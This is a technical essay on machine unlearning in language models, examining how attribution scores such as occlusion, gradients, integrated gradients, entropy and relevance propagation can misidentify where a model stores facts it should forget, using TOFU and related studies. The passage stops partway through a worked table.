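# When attribution scores misidentify where a model stores knowledge it should forget

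## How attribution scores are used to choose what a model forgets

Machine unlearning alters a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. Large language models memorise part of their training text. That part can include someone's social security number, passages from a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help a person make a biological weapon. Privacy law is another reason for unlearning, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites European and Californian rules that oblige companies to delete a person's data on request.

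Many unlearning methods first look for the parts of the text or the model that carry the unwanted knowledge. They compute attribution scores, which estimate how much each word, neuron or weight (also called a parameter, a number set during training) contributes to an output. They then act only on the parts with the highest scores. This works only if the scores identify the right parts, which they sometimes fail to do.

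Zhang and colleagues divide the training examples into a forget set, whose influence the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Retraining from scratch would produce that model, but it usually takes too much compute when the model is large, so most methods adjust the trained model instead.

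The simplest adjustment is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights in the opposite direction on the forget set, so that the loss rises. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's output soon degrades into gibberish, because the updates stay just as strong after a fact has gone. Their alternative, negative preference optimisation, multiplies the updates by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r is the current probability of the unwanted answer divided by its original probability and β is a positive setting. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely.

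Judging any such method requires comparing its result with the ideal model, which nobody has when the facts to be forgotten concern real people mentioned throughout web text. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* by using fictitious people. They had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, then fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. A model could have learned these facts only from fine-tuning, so a copy of the original model fine-tuned on just the remaining authors is a nearly ideal reference and takes little compute to train.

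One TOFU question is about the genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. For every forgotten question, Maini and colleagues divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer. They then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of these ratios with the distribution in the reference model, and call the test's p-value forget quality. A high value means the test found no difference between the two models, which doesn't prove that there is none. A second measure, model utility, combines performance on the retained authors, real authors and general facts about the world. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU and also grades its methods by forget quality.

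The first results were poor. With two authors to forget, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05. With more authors, the models that did forget became unusable, and one reply about an author ended in "running running running". In one run they examined closely, performance fell sharply on both the forgotten and the retained authors. It fell less on questions about real authors and hardly at all on general facts, so the damage was worst on facts that resembled the target.

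If the unwanted facts sit in a small set of a model's weights, a developer who alters only those weights ought to spare the neighbouring facts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) call this localised unlearning in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, and they object that earlier work did not test the approach's central assumption.

A similar argument applies to the text. In the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words contain the fact to be forgotten. Gradient ascent on the whole sentence also makes the model less likely to produce "in the genre of", a phrase it needs for many other answers.

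### Where a transformer could keep a fact

Large language models are typically transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one, called the token's running state or residual stream. The state passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. As *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, each part computes something from the state and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the state into a probability for every possible next token.

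Attention copies information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the state at "writes" can hold something about Carmen Montenegro. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one token's state at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention as routing information and the MLP as refining it.

Most searches for stored facts concentrate on the MLP, largely because of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each one consists of many hidden units, or MLP neurons, and every neuron has two lists of weights, a key k and a value vector v. The neuron compares the incoming state x with its key to get an activation m, and then adds m copies of its value vector to the running state.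 Leaving out a constant term, the layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … , where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

Here g is a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. Under this interpretation, the key detects a pattern in the text, and the value vector makes certain next words more likely.

Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, sampled 160 neurons, and collected the 25 text openings that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, such as openings about television shows. The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often the word a value vector favoured most was the actual next word in its neuron's top example. The two matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, which is rare but far above chance, and almost never in the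 lower layers.

A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it. The MLP neuron is still a sensible unit to score, but this work gives little reason to expect one neuron per fact.

### How the scores work

Let f be the output of interest, such as the probability of the right answer, and xᵢ the part to score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) presents the three scores below in a common notation.

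Occlusion removes, masks or zeroes the part and records how far the output falls:

occlusion score = f(x) − f(x with part i removed)

Researchers usually call this ablation when the part is inside the model. The method is easy to understand but slow, since every part needs its own run of the model, and the network that Geva and colleagues studied has 65,536 MLP neurons. It can also mislead. Training may never have included an input with that part missing, so the output may change because the input is unusual, or off-distribution, rather than because the information is missing.

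The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the part changes very slightly:

gradient score = ∂f/∂xᵢ

One backward pass through the network computes this number for every part at once, which is largely why it is popular. Some methods use its absolute value, and some use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the output.

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, often all zeros, to the actual values x:

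integrated gradients score = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 steps. The scores for all the parts sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

The entropy score works differently, because it involves no change to anything. It measures how uncertain the model is as it predicts a word:

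entropy score = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability the model gives v at that position. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use this entropy to decide how strongly to make the model forget each word. They reason that a name such as "Carmen" has high entropy because it has many plausible alternatives, while a word like "the" is often the only word that fits.

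Developers apply these scores to two kinds of object, the first of which is the words in the text. They score each word of a forget-set answer, then weight its share of the loss according to that score or drop low-scoring words altogether. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, score words with a form of occlusion. They mask all the nouns in the question, measure how far the log-probability of each answer word shifts, and combine the result with the entropy score.

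Developers can also score the model's parameters. They score neurons or weights, freeze all but the few with the highest scores, and run gradient ascent or a similar method on those. Every word stays in the loss unless the developer also selects words, which on its own would let every weight change. Entropy can only be used to score words, because it is a property of a prediction and a single neuron doesn't make predictions.

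The choice of score matters a good deal because attribution methods can disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### A fact stored twice

A tiny example shows how scores can go wrong with no mistake in the arithmetic. It comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who drew it as a small network with two inputs. Suppose instead that a model holds one fact in two stores, a and b, and that the probability of the right answer is

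f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

Both stores are fully on, so a = b = 1. Their sum is 2, the cap brings it down to 1, and the model answers correctly every time.

Under occlusion, setting a to 0 leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so a scores 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0. Both gradients are 0 too, because the function is flat at a sum of 2 and slightly reducing a or b doesn't change the output. Anyone ranking neurons by either score would put these two at the bottom of the list and would not remove the fact.

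Integrated gradients raises both stores, a and b, together from 0 to 1. At a point α along the path, their sum is 2α. The output rises until α reaches 0.5, so the gradient with respect to a is 1 up to that point. After that, the cap applies and the gradient is 0. The integral is 0.5 for each store, and the two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

This result depends on both stores rising together. If a rises from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the sum never drops below the cap and a scores 0 again. In general, when only one part changes, completeness makes its integrated gradient equal the change in output from removing it, which is its occlusion score. A version of integrated gradients that raises one neuron at a time therefore misses the same stores that occlusion does.

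The entropy score fails too. When the model puts all its probability on the right word, the entropy at that word is 0, the lowest possible. If the model had only half learned the fact and split its probability evenly between the right word and one other, the entropy would be log 2, or about 0.69, and the half-learned fact would rank above the fully learned one. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that models may predict deeply memorised facts with low entropy, which is one reason they pair the score with masking.

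Integrated gradients look best here, but they have a weakness that matters for unlearning. Sarpong and Commey consider a different function, f(a, b) = ab, in which the answer requires both stores. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients are again 0.5 each.

| How the fact depends on the stores | Occlusion (a, b) | Gradient (a, b) | Integrated gradients from zero (a, b) | Enough to erase the fact |
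|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either store is enough: min(1, a + b) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | Remove both |
| Both stores are needed: ab | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | Remove either one |

A developer who sees 0.5 and 0.5 can't tell whether removing one store will make the model forget the fact. Removing a and b together would reveal the duplicate in the first row, but the developer would need to suspect that pair already. The network in Geva and colleagues' study has about 2.1 billion pairs of MLP neurons, and a fact could have more than two stores. They found that hundreds of neurons per layer contribute to each prediction, which makes some duplication plausible, though they did not test for it.

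### What "where the knowledge is" can mean

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use "where" in several senses. Sometimes it means the place from which the knowledge can be read out. To test for this, an experimenter trains a small classifier on the activity of a few neurons. If the classifier recovers the answer, those neurons contain the information in some form. In the two-store model, this test succeeds on either *a* or *b* alone.

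Other researchers use a fact's location to mean the place where intervening changes the model's behaviour. They look for it with ablation or with causal tracing, which involves corrupting an input and restoring one internal state at a time to see how far the model recovers the right answer. In this sense, the fact is at a and b jointly rather than at a, because zeroing a alone doesn't change the model's behaviour.

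The place where an edit works is a set of weights that a developer can change to remove the fact while leaving other behaviour intact. These weights need not store the fact. For example, the developer could leave a and b alone and add a later component c that subtracts 1 whenever the model is asked about this fact. The model would stop giving the answer, so the edit would work even though c never held the fact.

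Evidence for one sense is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, reading a fact out of some neurons doesn't show that the model uses those neurons to answer. Occlusion tests the second sense, and gradients approximate occlusion for small changes, but unlearning depends on the third. Component c is plausible too. Lee and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues in which current unlearning methods mostly changed how the model retrieves a fact and left the value vectors largely unchanged.

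### Random controls and relearning tests

A developer might score every value vector, run unlearning on only the top 10%, and find the facts gone with most other abilities intact. The score may not explain this success, because any 10% might have worked just as well. Freezing the other 90% limits the damage to other abilities, whichever vectors are trained, and an optimiser that can change thousands of vectors has many ways to make an answer unlikely.

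To test whether the attribution score helps, the developer repeats the same procedure on an equal number of randomly chosen parts as a control. Only the difference between the two results counts in favour of the score. Lee and colleagues ran such a comparison with the top 10% of value vectors, averaging the control over three random draws because a single draw can do well by chance. The two runs must also do similar damage to the knowledge the model should keep, since almost any method can remove more of the target knowledge by damaging more of the rest.

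A score can beat the control without having found the fact. If it simply favours the most active neurons, zeroing the ones it ranks highest will do more damage than zeroing random ones, because highly active neurons affect the model's outputs in general. Results on the retain set help to detect this problem.

The other check deals with knowledge that a model still holds but no longer expresses. Maini and colleagues warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model starts to answer wrongly while its probability for the old answer stays the same. Forget quality guards against this because it is based on the probabilities of right and wrong answers, not on the model's written replies. But forget quality can't detect component c, which makes the probabilities look right while both stores remain intact.

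In a relearning test, the experimenter briefly trains the unlearned model on other data, or on a little of the forgotten data, to see whether the rest returns. Suppose one component like c suppresses all 20 answers about a TOFU author. Retraining on a single answer weakens the component, so the other 19 return too. A model that was never trained on the author would learn that one answer but not most of the others. The experimenter has to retrain this second model in the same way for comparison, because some answers are easy to guess from related ones and a higher score alone means little. The test can show that facts were still in the model, but it can't show that they were removed, because facts that don't return may only have needed longer training or a different prompt.

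## Sanity checks: scores that look right but do not track the model

An older and easier check than the random control tests whether a score depends at all on what the model has learned. A model with random weights contains no learned knowledge, so a method that gives it much the same scores as a trained model can't be locating knowledge in either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on attribution methods for image classifiers, and some widely used methods failed.

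Each of these methods, which include the plain gradient and integrated gradients, produces a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the model's answer. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient but discards negative values each time it passes back through a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from guided backpropagation.

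### Randomising the weights, then the labels

For the first test, Adebayo and colleagues took Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, and computed a map for a picture of a junco, a small bird. They replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. Then they worked down through the network in 17 steps until no learned weights remained, comparing each new map with the original. Their measures included rank correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact, and repeated the test on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

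The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel's value, so a black pixel scores zero whatever the gradient is, and the image stays visible in the scores. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly, replied that the method passes if the signs are kept. The same thing could happen inside a language model, where integrated gradients multiply by a neuron's activation.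 If a developer ranks neurons by the absolute value of that score, the top of the list may be mostly very active neurons.

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten 0. Someone could easily mistake that map for a sensible explanation, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

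Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model but produces strikingly similar pictures. They also showed how the architecture alone can produce edges. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern changes wherever the image has an edge.

### What the critics found

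A map can also stay the same without the method being at fault. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both may be right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a chosen group of five. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both photographs in a random one. The method can therefore respond to what a model has learned, and it failed in 2018 partly because of the images. They concluded that the check may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since guided backpropagation and the plain gradient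 both pass on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and measured how far the model's prediction fell. On this occlusion test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did too. LRP starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

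Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to unit j, and R is relevance. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, those inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2.

Binder and colleagues gave two reasons for the conflict. First, the 2018 check favours noisy methods. A method that produced random dots would score almost perfectly, because two sets of random dots don't resemble each other, and gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise. Second, randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place, because strong activations from the intact lower layers tend to dominate the random weights above them. Suppose a random unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group outweighs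 a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3% of the time. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method whose map changes more is not necessarily better. They recommend using the check only as a yes-or-no test.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the attribution map separately from the calculation that produces it. After an image transformer was fully randomised, a version of LRP still produced maps with a rank correlation of 0.45 to the originals, although the routes by which it passed relevance back had changed about as much as they could. That change doesn't make the map more reliable for someone choosing what to edit, because they see only the final scores, which still looked partly the same.

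A score that passes these tests responds to the model, but it may not find the right part. The gradient passed both tests in 2018, yet it gives zero to both copies of a fact stored twice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) also treat passing as necessary but not sufficient in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which applies sanity checks to measures of how well a description such as "pets" fits a neuron. They checked whether each measure drops when the description becomes too narrow or too broad, and only 5 of 18 passed. For example, a measure that checks only the inputs that activate a neuron most scores "animal" as high as "pets" for a neuron that responds only to cats and dogs. Geva and colleagues' patterns for MLP neurons came from top-activating text, so they may be too broad in the same way.

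### Seven ways to rank the rows of a language model

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues tested attribution scores inside language models by deleting the neuron rows that the scores ranked lowest and highest. A neuron row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the MLP part of a layer. LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has about 1.4 million of them. Rows don't correspond neatly to MLP neurons. For example, zeroing one row in the last matrix of an MLP removes one coordinate from every value vector in the layer.

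They compared seven selectors, or ways of ranking the rows:

- Random gives each row a random score.
- Magnitude is the average absolute weight in the row.
- Wanda multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of the input it acts on and adds up the results: sᵢ = Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| · RMS(Xⱼ), where RMS is the root mean square over sample text.
- Mean activation is the average absolute value of the row's output.
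- LRP is a version of relevance propagation adapted to attention.
- Integrated gradients use 16 steps from a baseline of zero.
- Consensus averages a row's rank under LRP and under integrated gradients.

Wanda normally scores individual weights for pruning, including in image models. Eswar and colleagues had to sum the scores over a row, so a bad result here isn't evidence against ordinary Wanda pruning.

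Eswar and colleagues ran every selector that needs text on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then zeroed the 30% of rows that a selector ranked lowest, without retraining, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on other passages. The intact LLaMA model has a perplexity of 10.6, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10.6 equally likely tokens. In a separate run, they zeroed the highest-ranked 30%. If a selector is good, the first run should damage the model little and the second should damage it a lot.

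They also measured rank stability, which is the rank correlation between the scores from 8 passages and those from all 128. Developers sometimes treat it as a quick sign of reliability. The last column of the table is average accuracy on eight standard question-answering and language tasks after the lowest-ranked rows are removed. The intact model gets 0.671.

| Selector (LLaMA-3.1-8B, 30% of rows) | Rank stability | Perplexity, lowest-ranked rows zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked rows zeroed | Task accuracy, lowest-ranked rows zeroed |
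|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | 0.316 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.308 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.285 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.299 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 0.383 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 0.392 |

Wanda and mean activation each rank the rows almost identically whichever passages are used, but the rows they rank as unimportant turn out to be essential. Weights don't depend on the text, and overall activation levels hardly change between passages, so rankings based on them are stable whether or not they are any good. Both selectors also ranked rows in roughly the opposite order from LRP and integrated gradients, with a rank correlation of -0.58 between Wanda and integrated gradients.

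This is a success for gradient-type scores. On all five models in the audit, even the worst of LRP, integrated gradients and consensus left perplexity at least 48 times lower than the best of the other four selectors did. However, zeroing by LRP leaves perplexity some 900 times lower than random zeroing does, but task accuracy no better, so by that measure both models are ruined. The ordering can also reverse when fewer rows are zeroed. On Google's Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while integrated gradients raised it to 57.

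### The right rows or just the right layers

A selector could do well just by avoiding the layers that matter most. Eswar and colleagues tested this with layer-matched controls, which zero the same number of rows in each layer as the selector did but choose those rows at random. For integrated gradients on LLaMA-3.1-8B, perplexity was 97.8 with the selector's rows and 1,301 with the control's, so the choice of rows within each layer helped a great deal. For LRP, the control did better, with a perplexity of 459 against the selector's 830. The control also beat LRP on Qwen3-8B, with 649 against 724.

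So LRP's large advantage over plain random zeroing came from how it spread its picks over the layers. Within those layers, removing its lowest-ranked rows was slightly worse than removing random ones. Eswar and colleagues use the controls mainly to defend the consensus ranking, which beats both, but comparing each method with its own control is more informative for anyone who plans to use a single score.

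### Does zeroing measure importance?

The off-distribution problem applies here too, since zeroing 30% of the rows changes a model drastically. Some researchers address it by retraining the model after the removal. Eswar and colleagues instead subtract the perplexity of the low-ranked run from that of the high-ranked run. They argue that this cancels the problem out, because any general effect of zeroing that many rows should appear in both runs.

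That works only if zeroing any row causes the same amount of shock. For example, a row that outputs 5 on every text carries no information, but later layers might rely on the 5, so zeroing it could do serious harm. A selector that ranks such rows highly looks as if it found important rows, and the subtraction doesn't correct for this at all. Replacing each row's output with its average would have been a gentler test.

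Their second argument is that random selection produces a gap near zero or below it. This shows that zeroing alone doesn't favour one end of a ranking. But the random gap was about minus 117,000 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and minus 3 billion on Gemma. Two random sets of rows should be equally important, so gaps of this size are due to chance. LRP's gap on Gemma was 2.4 million, less than a thousandth the size of the random one.

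Raw perplexity is a poor scale here. LLaMA-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Anything higher means that the broken model is confidently wrong. How confidently matters little, but it determines the gap. On Qwen3-8B, zeroing the rows that magnitude scores as unimportant raises perplexity to 7.4 million, while zeroing those that integrated gradients scores as unimportant raises it to 229. Yet magnitude has a gap of 1.65 billion and integrated gradients one of 27 million, which would make magnitude 60 times better.

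Subtracting the logarithms, which compares average losses, gives 5.4 for magnitude and 11.7 for integrated gradients and restores the sensible order. The perplexity after removing the low-ranked rows, together with task accuracy, is better evidence than either gap.

### From general importance to one behaviour

All of this concerns rows that matter for ordinary text, but a developer who wants to remove one fact needs to find the rows that store it. The perplexity test covers at most 131,072 tokens. Suppose a row held only the genre of Carmen Montenegro's books, and zeroing it raised the loss on two of those tokens by 10 each. Perplexity would rise from 10.600 to about 10.602. A perfect ranking by general importance would therefore put this row near the bottom, and would put the rows that unlearning should leave alone at the top.

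Eswar and colleagues' second experiment is closer to what unlearning needs because it looks for a single behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They used 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five topics. For each row, they estimated how strongly it pushes the model to open with a word like "Sure" rather than "Unfortunately" on harmful prompts, then subtracted the same effect on harmless prompts and a penalty for rows that matter to ordinary text. They then zeroed the highest-scoring rows, usually the top 0.5% to 10%, to make the model refuse more often.

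On LLaMA-3.1-8B, refusals of hateful requests rose from 49% to 82% with LRP and 84% with integrated gradients, while refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed below 2%. Mean activation cut refusals of hateful requests to 12%. Layer-matched controls for LRP averaged 27% over three random draws. On medical requests, the refusal rate was 77% with LRP's rows and 0.3% with the controls.

These controls answer the off-distribution objection better than the subtraction does, since the edited model still writes fluent text on topics such as hate and crime. However, they aren't quite fair. Eswar and colleagues chose LRP's rows with a penalty that spares rows needed for ordinary language, but chose the random rows without it, so some controls may have failed to refuse because they could no longer answer properly. They also picked LRP's settings for the highest refusal rate and did no such search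 for the controls. For hate and crime, the edit also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 22 to 34 percentage points from 51%, and made the model refuse far more prompts that only sound dangerous.

LRP and integrated gradients gave similar results but selected largely different rows. Of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1% for a topic, only 3% to 6% were picked by both, so each method shared about 6% to 11% of its picks with the other. Eswar and colleagues conclude that many different sets of rows are enough to produce refusal, but say they did not test whether any set is necessary.

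A developer needs only one sufficient set to make a model refuse, but unlearning a fact that has several copies requires finding all of them. A score that reliably finds only one copy would still pass a test like this.

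## Masked text the model never saw: choosing which words to unlearn

Masking words in a text raises the same off-distribution problem as zeroing rows in a network. The question "What genre does Carmen Montenegro mainly write in?" becomes "What ___ does ___ ___ mainly write in?" when its nouns are masked. A model that could answer the original will give "historical fiction" a lower probability, partly because the author's name is missing. But the masked question is also broken English of a kind that was rare in training, and that alone may shift the model's predictions for every word of the answer. An occlusion score measures only the combined effect. Causal tracing, which corrupts the input with random noise, has the same problem.

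### Retraining after the removal

Inputs that look unfamiliar to a model can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier that labels 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and most of the original fall came from the images looking unfamiliar.

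Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test of attribution scores called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They score the pixels of every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring 10% to 90%, train five new networks on the result and measure their accuracy. If the score is good, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every percentage removed, on photographs of everyday objects, food and birds. All three had seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. Two other methods did far better than random removal. Both compute 15 score maps from noisy copies of each image, then one averages the squares of the maps and the other takes their variance.

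A developer wants to know whether the original model relied on certain inputs, while ROAR measures something slightly different, whether a retrained model can manage without them. Hooker and colleagues demonstrate ROAR on artificial examples of 16 numbers each, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. Without retraining, a simple linear model got worse almost at once. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone, which they count as correctly identifying a bad ranking. However, all 16 numbers share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 to cancel that noise in the other four, so the original model did rely on them.

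Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the scores. They also note that when the input contains the same information twice, accuracy may not fall until both copies are removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. A more practical objection for unlearning is that a developer able to retrain a language model from scratch could simply leave out the forget set.

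An attribution score can also do better on ROAR for a reason unrelated to the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and a network can learn to work around scattered gaps more easily than one large one. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks had an accuracy of 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. A score that picks pixels in clumps will therefore look better on ROAR whether or not it picks the right ones.

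### Making masks familiar

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposed a remedy that keeps a single model. Its argument starts from a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask marker, which the model never saw in training, so its output depends mostly on its random starting weights and on settings the designer chose. As an invented example, suppose "good" gets a positive probability of 0.95 in two training runs, but the marker gets 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. The occlusion score for "good" is then 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, though both models learned the same thing about the word.

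Their solution is to train on masked text from the start. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps the label but only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Averaged over six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 percentage points and raised accuracy on masked text by as much as 22.9 points.

Training models on masked text also changed the measured importance of words. Hase and colleagues searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, removing these words lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models but by only 32 in models trained on masked text. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 87 and 85. The model's unfamiliarity with masked text can therefore account for a large share of a score or almost none of it, and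 the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

How words are removed also matters. In ordinary models, Hase and colleagues got the best accuracy on damaged text by inserting the mask marker or hiding words from the attention layers. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower when they replaced a word's vector with zeros. They ran these comparisons on BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in masked words, so the marker was already part of their training. Llama-2 and similar models were trained to predict the next word, without masked text.

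Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random seed. The training would also need to be changed for unlearning. Giving masked text its original label is harmless in a classifier, but pairing a masked question about Carmen Montenegro with its original answer would teach the model to answer "historical fiction" even when the question doesn't identify the author. A developer could instead train the model on masked text about other things, but would then be scoring a slightly different model from the one that needs to forget.

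*Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) avoids masks by training two assistant models on different parts of the data and selecting the words on which their predictions differ. If only one model was trained on text about Montenegro, their predictions should differ on "Historical" and match on "of". Because both models receive ordinary text, the off-distribution problem doesn't arise, but the developer has to train two extra models.

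### Scoring answer words with a masked question

Wu and Zhou's combination of noun masking and entropy, called TokenUnlearn, uses masks without either remedy. For the i-th word of the answer, yᵢ, the masking score is

Δᵢ = | log p(yᵢ | question, earlier answer words) − log p(yᵢ | masked question, earlier answer words) |

Hᵢ is the entropy score at the same position with the question intact. After rescaling both numbers to run from 0 to 1 within each example, they combine them:

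φᵢ = 0.7 × (rescaled Δᵢ) + 0.3 × (rescaled Hᵢ)

The main version, hard selection, applies the unlearning loss only to the 20% of words with the highest φ. A softer version keeps every word and weights it in proportion to exp(φᵢ / 0.5).

An invented example shows how each score can lead to the wrong choice of words. Suppose a model has memorised the answer "Carmen Montenegro signed her first contract with Larkmoor", where Larkmoor is a publisher. It predicts "Larkmoor" with probability 0.99 and gives the remaining 0.01 to one other word, so the entropy is about 0.06, too low for the entropy score to pick out the one word that holds the fact. The model is less sure of "with", giving it 0.6 and "at" 0.4. Suppose also that masking the question lowers the probability of "with" to 0.1, only because the masked question is garbled. The masking score of "with" is then log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79, although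 the word contains no information about the publisher.

Wu and Zhou reply to the first half of this by describing the two signals as complementary, because masking should reveal the memorised facts that entropy misses. That works if masking the question removes the fact. The table assumes that some other word in the answer scores 0 on both signals.

| Probability of "Larkmoor" with the question masked | Δ for "Larkmoor" | φ for "Larkmoor" | φ for "with" |
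|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

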